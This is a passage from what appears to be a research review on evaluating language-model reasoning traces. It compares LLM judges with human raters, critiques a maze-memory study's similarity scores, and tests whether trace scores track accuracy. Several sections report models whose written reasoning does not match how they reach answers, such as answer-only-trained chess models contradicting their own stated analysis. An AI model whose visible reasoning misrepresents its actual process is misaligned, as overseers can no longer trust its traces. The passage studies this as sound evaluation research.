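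The judge never assigned the label "substantially different". In one pair, the first trace eliminated every option of a multiple-choice question and the second gave the answer directly. The annotators labelled the reasoning substantially different, but the judge labelled it the same. The judge was within one category of the human majority in 95.6% of cases, but on this three-point scale a judge that always assigned the middle label would reach 100%.

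The annotators weren't very consistent with each other either. Two annotators chose the same label 63.3% of the time, while the judge and an annotator did so 57.6% of the time. The labels describe how similar two traces are rather than their quality. Two sound solutions can use different methods, so a low structural score doesn't mean that either trace is bad.

### Agreement by trace and by model

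Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report agreement on both single traces and model averages. Ten models planned simulated experiments to find which of 20 possible mechanisms was behind a chemical reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded 1,200 of their traces from 0 to 2 on four parts of the reasoning. The researchers averaged the two grades, leaving out any grade a judge gave its own trace.

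The models differed most on two of the four parts: "experiment design" (whether the proposed experiment tests the difference between the remaining mechanisms) and "prediction" (whether the trace states what each mechanism would produce). One good trace proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, because one mechanism should then stall while two others kept going. A weaker trace identified a real difference between two mechanisms but proposed adding the reaction's product, which didn't test that difference directly.

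One of the paper's authors graded 30 traces, and two independent researchers with chemistry expertise graded 60, six from each model. The table gives Spearman's rho.

| Who is compared | Design, by trace | Design, by model | Prediction, by trace | Prediction, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and judges | 0.429 | 0.746 | 0.675 | 0.850 |
| First expert and judges | 0.407 | 0.579 | 0.590 | 0.862 |
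| Second expert and judges | 0.535 | 0.820 | 0.723 | 0.920 |
| The two experts | 0.727 | 0.596 | 0.651 | 0.940 |
| The two judges | 0.545 | 0.982 | 0.768 | 0.963 |

The judges agreed with each expert on prediction about as well as the experts agreed with each other, both for single traces and for model averages. On experiment design, the experts agreed with each other about single traces much more than either agreed with the judges. This difference does not appear in the model averages, which are also imprecise because there are only ten models. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' agreement on the design averages runs from −0.26 to 0.91.

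The two judges ranked the models almost identically, partly because that comparison used 40 traces per model instead of six, which averages out more random error. Judges can share biases, so their agreement isn't evidence that they were right.

A low correlation can also come from a lack of variation. On a third aspect of the reasoning, whether the model had updated its beliefs correctly, the author's and the judges' grades had a correlation of only 0.282 by trace, even though they differed by just 0.25 points on average. Nearly all the traces got high grades, so there were few differences to rank.

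Across the ten models, average trace scores correlated strongly with how often the model identified the right mechanism (rho = 0.92 for experiment design and 0.74 for prediction). However, raising a model's trace score didn't reliably improve its accuracy. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the models to work through the four parts explicitly, the average trace score for prediction rose for all nine, but accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

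### Why the studies point different ways

The strength of the judge doesn't explain these results. GPT-5.6 is far more capable than the small models that graded the statistics answers, but it agreed less with people. Kendall's tau also tends to be smaller than Spearman's rho on the same data, so the real difference in agreement is probably larger than the reported one.

The tasks explain more of the difference in agreement. The statistics answers ranged from excellent to badly wrong, so a judge with the reference solution could assess much of their quality by checking the result. In the multilingual study, both traces came from the same capable model and always had the right answer. The judge had no reference solution and had to decide how much two acceptable arguments differed.

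The rubrics also differed. Kuroki and colleagues describe what a trace must contain for each grade, such as a prediction tied to a specific mechanism. The label "partially different" requires much more interpretation, and neither the annotators nor the judge applied it consistently. Even with a detailed rubric, raters agreed more easily on whether a trace contained a prediction than on whether an experiment was well chosen.

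Only the experiment-planning study averages its scores by model, and its correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 are based on those averages. The multilingual study's 0.235 is for single pairs of traces, so it should be compared with the experiment-planning study's trace-level figures, which range from 0.407 to 0.723 for the two experts, rather than with the averaged ones.

### Ranking models and choosing traces

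On experiment design, the root mean square difference between the judges' grades and the author's was 0.508 points on the 0–2 scale. That is a large error for one trace, but random errors of this size would shrink to about 0.508 / √120, or 0.05 points, when averaged over the 120 traces per model. The true figure is somewhat larger because the 120 traces cover only 40 reactions.

A judge can be good enough to rank models if there are many traces per model and the gaps between models are well above the error that remains after averaging. It must also not consistently overrate or underrate particular models. Researchers can check this by having people rate some traces from every model, then comparing the average difference between judge and human ratings across models.

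The same judge may be poor at picking the best of several solutions or choosing traces for training data. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, trace-level correlations of 0.407 and 0.535 would mean that the judge ranked two traces in the same order as the expert in about 64% and 69% of pairs. Agreement could be lower among traces by one model on one problem, which may differ much less. Measuring agreement within such groups would therefore test the judge better for these uses than measuring it across a mixed collection.

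Unanimous top grades from the judges may be more dependable. Excluding traces written by the judge models, both judges gave full marks for experiment design to 21 of the traces that the experts also graded. Each expert gave full marks to 20 of the 21. This supports keeping traces that both judges rate highly, although the experts may have been generous with the other traces too. No trace in the sample got zero from both judges for experiment design, so there is no comparable evidence for discarding traces.

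## A maze study in which the three scores disagree

In April 2026, Li and colleagues applied all three scores to the same traces to test whether language models build an internal map of a maze and reuse it. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat on 50 mazes of each size, from 5×5 to 9×9 cells. To detect reuse, they compared each model's traces for an earlier and a later question about the same maze. The earlier trace could be wrong, so a high score here means only that the model repeated itself.

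### The mazes and the questions

The models received each maze as text, either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of characters. In the first task, they had to find the shortest path from start to goal, and Li and colleagues did not score their traces. When told to think step by step, Gemini solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes from the list and 34% from the grid. Claude solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes from the list with that instruction and none without it. Li and colleagues used the list format for the two tasks in which they scored the traces.

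In the repeated-question task, one prompt contains four true-or-false questions about a maze, and the last is identical to the first. Each asks whether one cell is closer to a second cell than to a third, measured along the open paths.

In the corner task, one prompt contains three questions about the top-left corner A, the top-right corner B, the bottom-left corner C, the bottom-right corner D and the centre M:

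- Is A closer to M than to B?
- Is D closer to M than to C?
- Is B closer to C than to M?

The last question depends on the distances from B to C and from B to M, and neither is an answer to the first two questions. The model can therefore reuse parts of the routes it has traced but can't copy a result, even though the prompt includes a hint that one answer may help with another and permission to reuse calculations. The last question may also be easier to guess. Without walls, C would be twice as far from B as M is, so a model that ignored the walls would answer "false" and probably be right more often than not.

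The paper's example maze has a more basic problem. It lists 23 connections, but joining 25 cells takes at least 24, and no path links ten of the cells to the other 15. The example's repeated question is whether cell (4,3) is closer to (0,3) than to (1,3), but neither can be reached from (4,3). Li and colleagues report that every test maze had a path from start to goal, so the printed list may be missing a connection. GPT-5-mini answered the first question correctly for all 50 of the 5×5 mazes, which also suggests that most of them were sound.

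### What the judge had to rate

The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For the repeated question, it rated from 0 to 100 how much of the reasoning, calculations and spatial information in the first trace was also in the last one. A score of 100 meant the last trace had all the key information from the first, and 50 meant it had about half. The judge also had to list what the traces shared and what was unique to each.

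This is a form of judged coverage that uses the earlier trace as the checklist. Unlike semantic coverage, it depends on the direction of the comparison. A later trace that contains everything in the earlier one plus much more can still score 100.

For the corner task, Li and colleagues prompt the judge for three scores: how much of the first trace appears in the last, how much of the second does, and whether the last trace combines the two. A model that reused a route from the first question and nothing from the second might get 60, 0 and 20. They report one judge score for each model and maze size, without stating whether it is one of the three or an average. They also don't state which earlier trace they used for ROUGE-L and semantic coverage in this task.

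Judge scores from the two tasks therefore aren't directly comparable. On 9×9 mazes, DeepSeek's traces for the repeated question had a ROUGE-L of 0.08 and a judge score of 87.62. In the corner task, its traces had a ROUGE-L of 0.50 and a judge score of 10.9. Some of this reversal is reasonable, because answers to different questions can share a template without sharing results, but we can't tell how much because the prompt also changed.

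### The repeated question

The table shows the results for the repeated question on 9×9 mazes. The last two columns give the share of correct answers the first and second time the model answered it.

| Model | Semantic coverage | ROUGE-L | Judge | Accuracy, first time | Accuracy, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.57 | 90.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.94 | 0.58 | 82.48 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
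| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 85.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.08 | 87.62 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The scores differ most for DeepSeek. Its two traces had almost nothing in common by ROUGE-L, but the judge rated the second as containing nearly all the key information from the first. Li and colleagues explain that DeepSeek gave only the final answer the second time. If that is right, the judge's score is far too high, because a final answer contains little of the earlier reasoning.

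The judge could also have been right, because DeepSeek's second trace may have given the main results in a few words, such as "True: 7 steps against 9". ROUGE-L would be low in either case because of its length ceiling. A 10-word answer copied entirely from a 240-word trace scores 2 × 10 / 250, or 0.08.

The judge's scores are open to doubt, however. They averaged between 82 and 97 on the repeated question for every model and maze size, even though the models behaved very differently. Gemini wrote out a full search of the maze both times, while DeepSeek skipped its working.

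*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested a closely related judge, Llama 3 8B, on 300 answers that nine people had also rated from 0 to 100. The judge's scores were 23 points too high on average, and their correlation with the average human rating was only 0.275. The average correlation between the human raters was 0.967. The judge's error may be different for the maze traces, because the answers in this test came from GPT-2, a very weak model, and the judge was rating quality rather than reuse.

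It is also unclear how repeatable such a judge's scores are. Tiwari's judge gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of the answers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a Llama 8B judge rated each response ten times, and only 40–50% of its ratings matched its most common one.

### What accuracy reveals about reuse

Claude and DeepSeek both had low ROUGE-L scores on the repeated question, so ROUGE-L alone makes their behaviour look similar, but their accuracy clearly differed.

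| Maze size | Claude, first time | Claude, second time | DeepSeek, first time | DeepSeek, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 6×6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 7×7 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 8×8 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 9×9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Claude's accuracy was the same both times at all five sizes, as it must be if a model copies its earlier answers. If its second answers had been unrelated to its first, the chance of five exact matches would be about 4 in a million. Its traces also contained phrases such as "From my previous analysis" or remarks that the question was the same. So Claude almost certainly reused its answers. Its average accuracy was 49%, about what guessing would give, while the judge's scores for it were all 85 or higher.

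DeepSeek can't have simply copied its answers, because on 9×9 mazes it went from 24 correct answers to 35, so at least 11 of the 50 changed. The likely reason is the answer format, which puts "True" or "False" before the explanation. The first time, DeepSeek had to answer before writing any working, and it was right 54% of the time on average. By the last question, it could use the explanation it had written for the first one, and its accuracy rose to 78%. Accuracy on the two questions in between was only 56% and 51%, so DeepSeek hadn't just become better at reading the maze.

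If this is what happened, DeepSeek made good use of its earlier working in the traces with the lowest ROUGE-L scores. That is an inference from the accuracy figures, and another possible explanation is that seeing a question twice helps by itself. A language model reads its prompt in order, so it processes the first copy of a question without seeing what comes later, but it can draw on the whole first copy when it processes the second. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3. Repeating the whole prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests without reasoning and never significantly reduced it.

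The gains can be very large when the model has to look something up in a list, as it does in these mazes. One model's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. On ordinary benchmarks, the gains can be much smaller. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy by 3.09 percentage points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, and by 0.67 with the default prompt.

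However, repetition doesn't explain DeepSeek's improvement well. Li and colleagues report that all four questions were in a single prompt, so DeepSeek had seen both copies before it gave its first answer. Any benefit from the second copy should have raised its accuracy on the first copy too.

A high ROUGE-L is just as hard to interpret as a low one. On small mazes, Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's traces for the repeated question were very similar to their earlier traces, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.85 and 0.89 at 5×5. Li and colleagues conclude that these models solved the question from scratch both times. But a model that reused its earlier trace by copying all of it would also get a high score.

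Gemini's accuracy rose at every size, for example from 0.78 to 0.92 at 7×7, so it didn't copy all its answers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.42 at 9×9, which contradicts Li and colleagues' remark that recomputing kept accuracy high. GPT-5-mini's visible text is an incomplete record of its work. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, such models reason in tokens that the API doesn't show. GPT-5-mini could have reused an earlier result in those hidden tokens and still written out a full explanation, or the reverse.

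### High similarity from missing answers

As the mazes in the corner task get larger, GPT-5-mini produces almost identical traces and gets almost every answer wrong.

| Maze size | Accuracy, last question | Semantic coverage | ROUGE-L | Judge | ROUGE-L predicted from missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 23.4 | – |
| 6×6 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 17.1 | 0.62 |
| 7×7 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
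| 8×8 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.93 |
| 9×9 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.0 | 0.98 |

An accuracy of 0.04 is 2 correct answers out of 50. If true and false are equally likely, the chance of doing that badly by guessing is about one in a trillion. A model could only be wrong that often if it worked out the right answer and then reversed it, or if nearly all the correct answers were the same and it always gave the other one. It is much more likely that GPT-5-mini gave no usable answer for most of the large mazes, and that the scoring script counted these as wrong and compared one stock phrase or placeholder with another. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues don't report it.

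Accuracy fell on all three corner questions together, to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.42 on the 7×7 mazes and to 0.04 on each at 9×9, as one would expect if whole responses were missing, since each response contains all three answers.

ROUGE-L also rises by about the right amount. Suppose a share p of the responses are normal and correct, with the ROUGE-L of 0.59 from the 5×5 mazes, and the rest are identical non-answers with a ROUGE-L of 1. The average is then:

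p × 0.59 + (1 − p) × 1

The predictions in the table use the accuracy on the last question as p, and all are within about 0.02 of the reported values. The other two scores fit less well. Identical texts should have pushed semantic coverage to about 0.99 at 8×8, but it was 0.96. The judge's average should have fallen by more than half at 7×7, but it hardly changed.

A token limit could have caused the missing answers. OpenAI warns that a model can use up its limit on hidden reasoning before it writes anything visible, and recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output to start with. Finding paths between the corners of a 9×9 maze probably takes a lot of reasoning because the paths are long. A script may also have failed to find the answers in the text.

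The saved responses would settle the question, but the study's online platform doesn't include them. Its upload script, *upload_to_hf.sh*, leaves out the folders of results and logs. The platform's code, *SpatialBench Gradio application*, plots the accuracy for each question, but its link to the experiment code is only a placeholder.

Of the three scores, only the judge's was low on these traces. But a judge score of 0 means only that the judge found no reuse, and a model that solved every question correctly from scratch should also get 0. Averaging accuracy over all maze sizes also hides the failures on large mazes. GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy of 51.5% in the corner task looks like guessing, but the model was near-perfect on small mazes and almost always wrong on large ones.

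### A coverage figure without a baseline

In the paper's tables, the semantic coverage of the traces ranges from 0.81 to 0.98, and only 10 of the 40 values are 0.96 or higher. The abstract, which the ICLR 2026 conference listing repeats, gives it as 96–99%. The score only compares two of a model's own traces, so it measures repetition rather than understanding. In the abstract, however, Li and colleagues treat high coverage as a sign of understanding that the models then failed to use.

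Even as a measure of repetition, the score needs a baseline, because some embedding models give high similarity scores to unrelated texts. Li and colleagues name the software library they used for embeddings but not the embedding model, so readers can't look up its typical values. Traces about the same maze would also share coordinates and stock phrases even if the language model reused nothing.

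Sun and colleagues measured such a baseline in their study of traces in different languages. Their floor is the average cosine similarity between sentences from traces for different questions. Their ceiling is a high percentile of the similarities between sentences and their own translations. They then rescale each similarity, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1:

calibrated similarity = (cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

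DeepSeek's semantic coverage of 0.82 corresponds to a cosine of 0.64. If its traces about different mazes had an average cosine of 0.2, the calibrated similarity would be 0.55, assuming a ceiling of 1. If that average were 0.6, the calibrated similarity would be only 0.10, so a coverage of 0.82 could reflect substantial repetition or hardly any.

A baseline still wouldn't show that whole-trace similarity identifies shared reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' data, 52–67% of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-answer similarity weren't in the top quarter for step-by-step similarity. If the two scores were unrelated, the figure would be 75%.

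Researchers can check a similarity score against independent labels. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether pairs of solutions to the same maths problem used the same approach. Its labels agreed with the embedding similarities for 83.9% of the pairs, but it labelled 22.8% of the high-similarity pairs as different. Li and colleagues report no such check, nor any human ratings of reuse to test their judge against.

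Repetition can also be a sign of failure. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning consisted of ten-word sequences copied from a long maths prompt. Accuracy was 55–64% when the overlap was below 0.4. With more overlap, accuracy fell to 11% and then to 0%, while the traces nearly tripled in length. The pattern remained among problems that needed the same number of steps, so differences in difficulty don't fully explain it.

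### Which conclusions hold up

These problems don't affect the path-finding results, which don't depend on any of the three scores. Three of the four models did much better with the list than with the grid when they reasoned step by step, which is good evidence that they depend on how the maze is presented. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, had similar and mostly poor results in both formats.

The conclusion about memory is much weaker. Li and colleagues write that the models treated even repeated questions as independent, and the platform's summary is "No spatial memory". Their evidence about Claude contradicts this, and DeepSeek's improvement probably does too. A model that solves a question again could still have a map of the maze, since a careful person might also retrace the route to check it.

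In the corner task, Li and colleagues found no references to earlier results in the traces of Claude, DeepSeek or GPT-5-mini, though Gemini sometimes wrote that it had already found a path. This is reasonable evidence that most models didn't openly reuse their work, but it doesn't rule out unmentioned reuse. Li and colleagues also compared accuracy on the last question with the average for the first two, and the differences ranged from −2.4 to +2.6 percentage points. With 250 mazes per model, random variation alone could produce differences of that size. The last question may also be easier or harder than the others, so even a large difference wouldn't prove reuse.

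The table lists measurements that would answer the remaining questions.

| Open question | Measurement | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Did DeepSeek use its earlier working? | Change a distance in its first explanation and let it continue | If the last answer follows the changed distance, it used the working |
| Did GPT-5-mini fail to answer? | Count empty, cut-off and unreadable responses, then raise the token limit | If accuracy recovers, the limit caused the collapse |
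| Is a semantic coverage of 0.82 high? | Score pairs of the same model's traces about different mazes | If these also score about 0.82, the value shows no reuse |
| Did DeepSeek's second trace repeat part of the first? | Report ROUGE-L precision and recall separately | High precision with low recall means a short excerpt |
| Can the judge recognise reuse? | Have two people rate a sample of trace pairs using the judge's prompts | If the judge agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other, its scores are usable |
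| Do the first two corner questions help with the last? | Ask the last question alone as well as after the others | Higher accuracy after the others means that they helped |

Li and colleagues could use their existing responses to count the missing answers, measure the baseline and separate precision from recall. Changing the distance, raising the token limit and asking a corner question alone would need new model runs, but these should take little compute because there are only 50 mazes per size.

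## Whether the scores track correct answers

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often compare a trace score with accuracy instead. If better-scoring traces come with more correct answers, they take this as a sign that the score measures good reasoning. They can make this comparison in three ways, and a score can do well on one and fail another.

### Three comparisons with accuracy

| Comparison | What it asks | Where it matters |
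|---|---|---|
| Between groups | Do models or benchmarks with higher average trace scores also have higher accuracy? | Ranking models |
| Within a question | When one model answers one question many times, do its correct answers have better traces than its wrong ones? | Picking the best of several answers |
| At equal accuracy | Do models that are right equally often write traces of different quality? | Finding flaws that accuracy doesn't show |

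Suppose two models each answer the same question ten times, with these results:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score of every trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 0.6 |

The more accurate model has the higher score, so the scores rank the models correctly by accuracy. But each model's correct and wrong answers have the same score, so the score can't help choose among that model's answers.

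Pooling all 20 traces hides the failure. The correct answers then average (9 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.75, the wrong ones average (1 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.6) / 8 = 0.63, and Somers' D is 0.63. The same happens if one model is tested on two benchmarks, an easy one (A) and a hard one (B).

### A score for the structure of an argument

*TRACE* reports a correlation of 0.741 with accuracy. Its score depends on the role of each sentence in the argument, not on whether the sentence is true. A small classifier gives each sentence one or more of eight labels. Six of them, including evidence, claim and qualifier, come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people keep track of their own thinking. The score is:

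TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved labels and combinations, averaged over the trace. A plain claim gets 1, and a claim with a qualifier such as "maybe" gets 0.5. Transition coherence scores the moves between neighbouring sentences. It subtracts the number of bad moves (such as monitoring to qualifier) from the number of good ones (such as evidence to claim), divides by the total number of moves and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

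The earlier faulty solution was "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14 euros. 20 − 14 = 6, so she gets 6 euros." If the classifier labels the first sentence as evidence and the second as a claim, the solution scores 1 on both parts and in total. The correct solution would get the same score. The paper acknowledges this weakness, and also that hesitant reasoning with a right answer can score badly.

The correlation of 0.741 is between averages. Each of its 273 points is the average for one of seven models on one of 39 benchmarks, over at most 100 traces. Most of the agreement seems to come from differences between benchmarks. For single models, the correlation across the 39 benchmarks was between 0.78 and 0.91. But averaging the published results over all the benchmarks gives a correlation across the seven models of only about 0.5, which isn't significantly different from zero with so few models. DeepSeek-R1,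 for instance, had higher accuracy than GPT-OSS-20B (about 76% versus 65%) but a lower average score (0.57 versus 0.59). A plausible explanation for the correlation across benchmarks is that models hedge more on hard questions, which lowers their scores, and also get more of those questions wrong.

The paper also reports that correct answers scored, on average, 0.038 to 0.071 higher than wrong ones, depending on the field. These averages pool many models and questions, so they could arise in the same way as the 0.75 and 0.63 in the example above. They don't show that the score can pick out the correct answer to a particular question.

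Another test measured agreement with a judge's preferences, not with correct answers. GPT-4.1 chose between responses by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to open-ended prompts. On mathematics, it chose the response with the higher TRACE score 64.37% of the time and the longer response only 36.78% of the time. These percentages fit a total of 87 comparisons, with 56 matches for TRACE and 32 for the longer response. Picking the shorter response would then have matched GPT-4.1's choice 55 times, only one fewer than TRACE, assuming the two responses were never equally long.

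### Chess traces at equal accuracy

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, compared the traces of equally accurate models. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to find the best move in chess puzzles and explain it. In answer-only training, the reward depended on the chosen move and the output format. In the other training method, the models first learned a fixed template for their traces. They were then also rewarded for claims that a program could check, such as whether a move captures a piece or how likely the move is to win.

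To hold accuracy equal, the researchers compared the most accurate checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from answer-only training with one from the alternative training that had almost the same accuracy. The accuracies were 50.7% and 50.5% for Qwen, and both were 53.9% for Llama. Three LLM judges, which also received a chess engine's analysis, rated the traces from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The table shows the average of the four ratings.

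| Judge | Qwen, answer-only | Qwen, checked claims | Llama, answer-only | Llama, checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.71 | 3.42 | 2.42 | 3.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.32 | 3.34 | 2.07 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.71 | 3.50 | 2.32 | 3.34 |

All three judges gave higher scores to the traces from training with checked claims, but their scores differed on where the traces improved. For Llama, GPT-4o's clarity rating rose by 2.3 points and Claude's by only 0.8, while Gemini's largest increase was 1.9 points, for completeness. Claude was the strictest judge, especially on fluency, where it gave 2 or less to 76% of Qwen's answer-only traces. Gemini tended to treat spotting a checkmate as enough to justify a move.

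One person also rated 50 of the traces. The rank correlation with Claude's ratings ranged from 0.69 for completeness to 0.89 for relevance. The researchers chose these traces to cover the full range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation.

The template may explain some of the judges' preference, since only one group of models had learned to use it and LLM judges often favour well-organised text. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison, in which both groups started from the template and a program compared their claims with a chess engine's analysis.

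| Measure | Qwen, answer-only | Qwen, checked claims | Llama, answer-only | Llama, checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found | 53.4% | 53.6% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Average error in stated win rate (percentage points) | 45.2 | 21.8 | 73.2 | 28.6 |
| Final move is the one the trace rated highest | 72.1% | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |

The win-rate errors include a 100-point penalty for each missing estimate, so they partly measure omissions. Models can also be expected to do better on claims they were trained to get right. But the accuracy figures don't show the difference. After answer-only training, Llama ended more than two-thirds of its traces with a move other than the one it had rated highest.

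Answer-only training improved the models but made their traces worse. Before this training, the models found the best move only about 21% of the time, but their final move matched their own analysis in at least 96% of puzzles. A smaller experiment on school mathematics gave a similar result. Two versions of a model answered 76.0% and 76.3% of the problems correctly, but 65.8% of the calculations in one version's traces were right, compared with 90.5% in the other's.

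Two models with equal accuracy may have solved different puzzles, so a stricter version of the experiment would compare their traces only on puzzles where both models chose the same move.

### Scores that track the reasoning but not the answer

A researcher who chooses between trace scores by how well they track correct answers may pick the wrong one. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automatic evaluators on coding tasks. In one dataset, GPT-4o decided whether each of 252 programs contained a bug, and three experts judged its reasoning sound in 153 cases. The table shows Somers' D for six of the evaluators, first against the experts' labels and then against whether the final answer was correct.

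| Evaluator | How it works | D, reasoning | D, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA | LLM judge with web search and a penalty for ignoring ambiguity | 0.435 | 0.282 |
| CaSE | LLM judge that grades each step using only the steps before it | 0.354 | 0.082 |
| AutoRace (adapted) | LLM judge with criteria drawn from examples of faulty reasoning | 0.206 | 0.184 |
| SocREval | LLM judge that first writes its own solution | 0.182 | 0.123 |
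| Plain LLM judge | One overall grade | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| ReCEval | Classifiers that check whether steps follow | −0.090 | −0.084 |

Comparing the two methods only on final answers would favor AutoRace over CaSE, although CaSE was much better at separating sound from faulty reasoning. Their 0.10 gap on final answers could be partly chance, but CaSE's drop from 0.354 to 0.082 is large.

The plain judge's D was close to zero on all four of the study's datasets. VERA, which Li, Chen and colleagues developed, uses the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so its advantage comes from its design. Removing VERA's search tool lowered its D from 0.28 to −0.04 on a dataset of real software issues, where a judge often needs outside documentation to check a claim.

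The study also compares the evaluators with final answers on a second dataset, CoderEval-RE. Every evaluator has identical results there for reasoning and for answers, so the dataset can't separate the two. The bug-detection data has only one trace per program, so it doesn't test whether a score can pick the right answer from several attempts.

None of these evaluators is a sentence-embedding score. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) tested such scores in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, but against planted damage and human ratings rather than accuracy. For the planted damage, they took traces from five models assessing political claims, made up to six changes to each trace, and checked whether scores fell as the number of changes rose. For the human ratings, three experts rated 150 traces from each of four reasoning datasets. The table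 gives Somers' D for both tests, and for planted damage it shows the range across the five models.

| Score | Planted damage | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, semantic alignment | 0.10 to 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| ROSCOE, semantic similarity | 0.12 to 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| LLM judge (Prometheus 7B) | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
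| MarODE | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The two ROSCOE rows are groups of reference-free scores based on embeddings. MarODE, Nandi and colleagues' own score, rewards traces in which neighbouring steps are close in meaning, penalises repetition and checks steps against the evidence. The judge is a small model. Its D on ProofWriter is exactly zero, so it may have given every trace the same grade.

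The embedding scores hardly agreed with the experts on three of the four datasets, so an embedding score that disagrees with accuracy is not necessarily measuring the reasoning instead.

### Models trained on invalid traces

Researchers have also trained models to write irrelevant traces and checked whether the models still answered correctly. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30×30-cell mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of how the search algorithm A* had explored it, and a correct path. The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes and trained new models on the mismatched examples. A* follows exact rules, so a program can check whether the log a model writes is valid for its maze.

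On one type of maze, a model trained without logs solved 10.0% of the problems, one trained on correct logs solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped logs solved 83.3%. On a second type, the model trained on correct logs solved 56.2% and the one trained on swapped logs solved 89.1%. The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid trace for a maze they solved. Swapped logs have the same format and vocabulary as correct ones, so these traces would probably score fairly high on ROUGE-L and semantic coverage.

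Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. For the model that had learned from correct logs of the second type, accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. Over the same period, the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The results on school-level problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* are more mixed. On problems like those in the training data, a model trained on answers alone did better than the one trained on swapped traces (88% against 82%), so the irrelevant traces didn't help. Mild scrambling did no harm. A model trained on traces with the words shuffled in roughly the first tenth of their sentences solved 99.9% of the familiar problems, though none of its traces were valid. It solved 60% of the hardest problems, compared with 58% for a model trained on clean traces.

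Even the model trained on clean data sometimes gave correct answers with invalid traces. On problems with 15 operations, the most in the training data, 0.5% of its correct answers had an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of them did. More than half of those invalid traces contained no arithmetic or formatting error, and the fault showed only when a program compared the steps with the problem.

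In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), two small pretrained models learned to answer questions from correct answers paired with incorrect traces. They still answered well, although incorrect traces lowered answer accuracy in one of the paper's comparisons.

High accuracy is evidence of good traces only if a model with bad traces would usually answer worse. These experiments show that this can be true of familiar problems without being true of harder ones.

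### How defenders of trace scoring reply

These results come from small models trained on narrow, artificial tasks, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* warns against applying its results directly to frontier models. It also found that the content of traces matters on hard problems. Of the problems with 23 operations, the model trained on clean traces solved 58%, and the one trained on swapped traces solved 17%, about what a model could get by always answering zero.

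Defenders can also point out that the experiments support checking traces. The researchers found the problem only because they had a program that could assess each trace separately from its answer.

A third reply is that rewarding better traces can improve answers. A small model reached 84.69% accuracy on school mathematics when *TRACE*'s structural score was part of the reward, compared with 77.86% when the reward used only accuracy and length. This suggests that the score captures something useful, but the paper doesn't show that the steps became more correct. In chess, though, rewarding checked claims greatly improved the traces but left accuracy almost unchanged, and in the experiment-planning benchmark, prompting for better traces didn't reliably raise accuracy.

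Finally, some people need the trace itself, such as a student learning from a solution or an engineer looking for a bug. A false step can mislead them even if the answer is right.

### When disagreement is a fault

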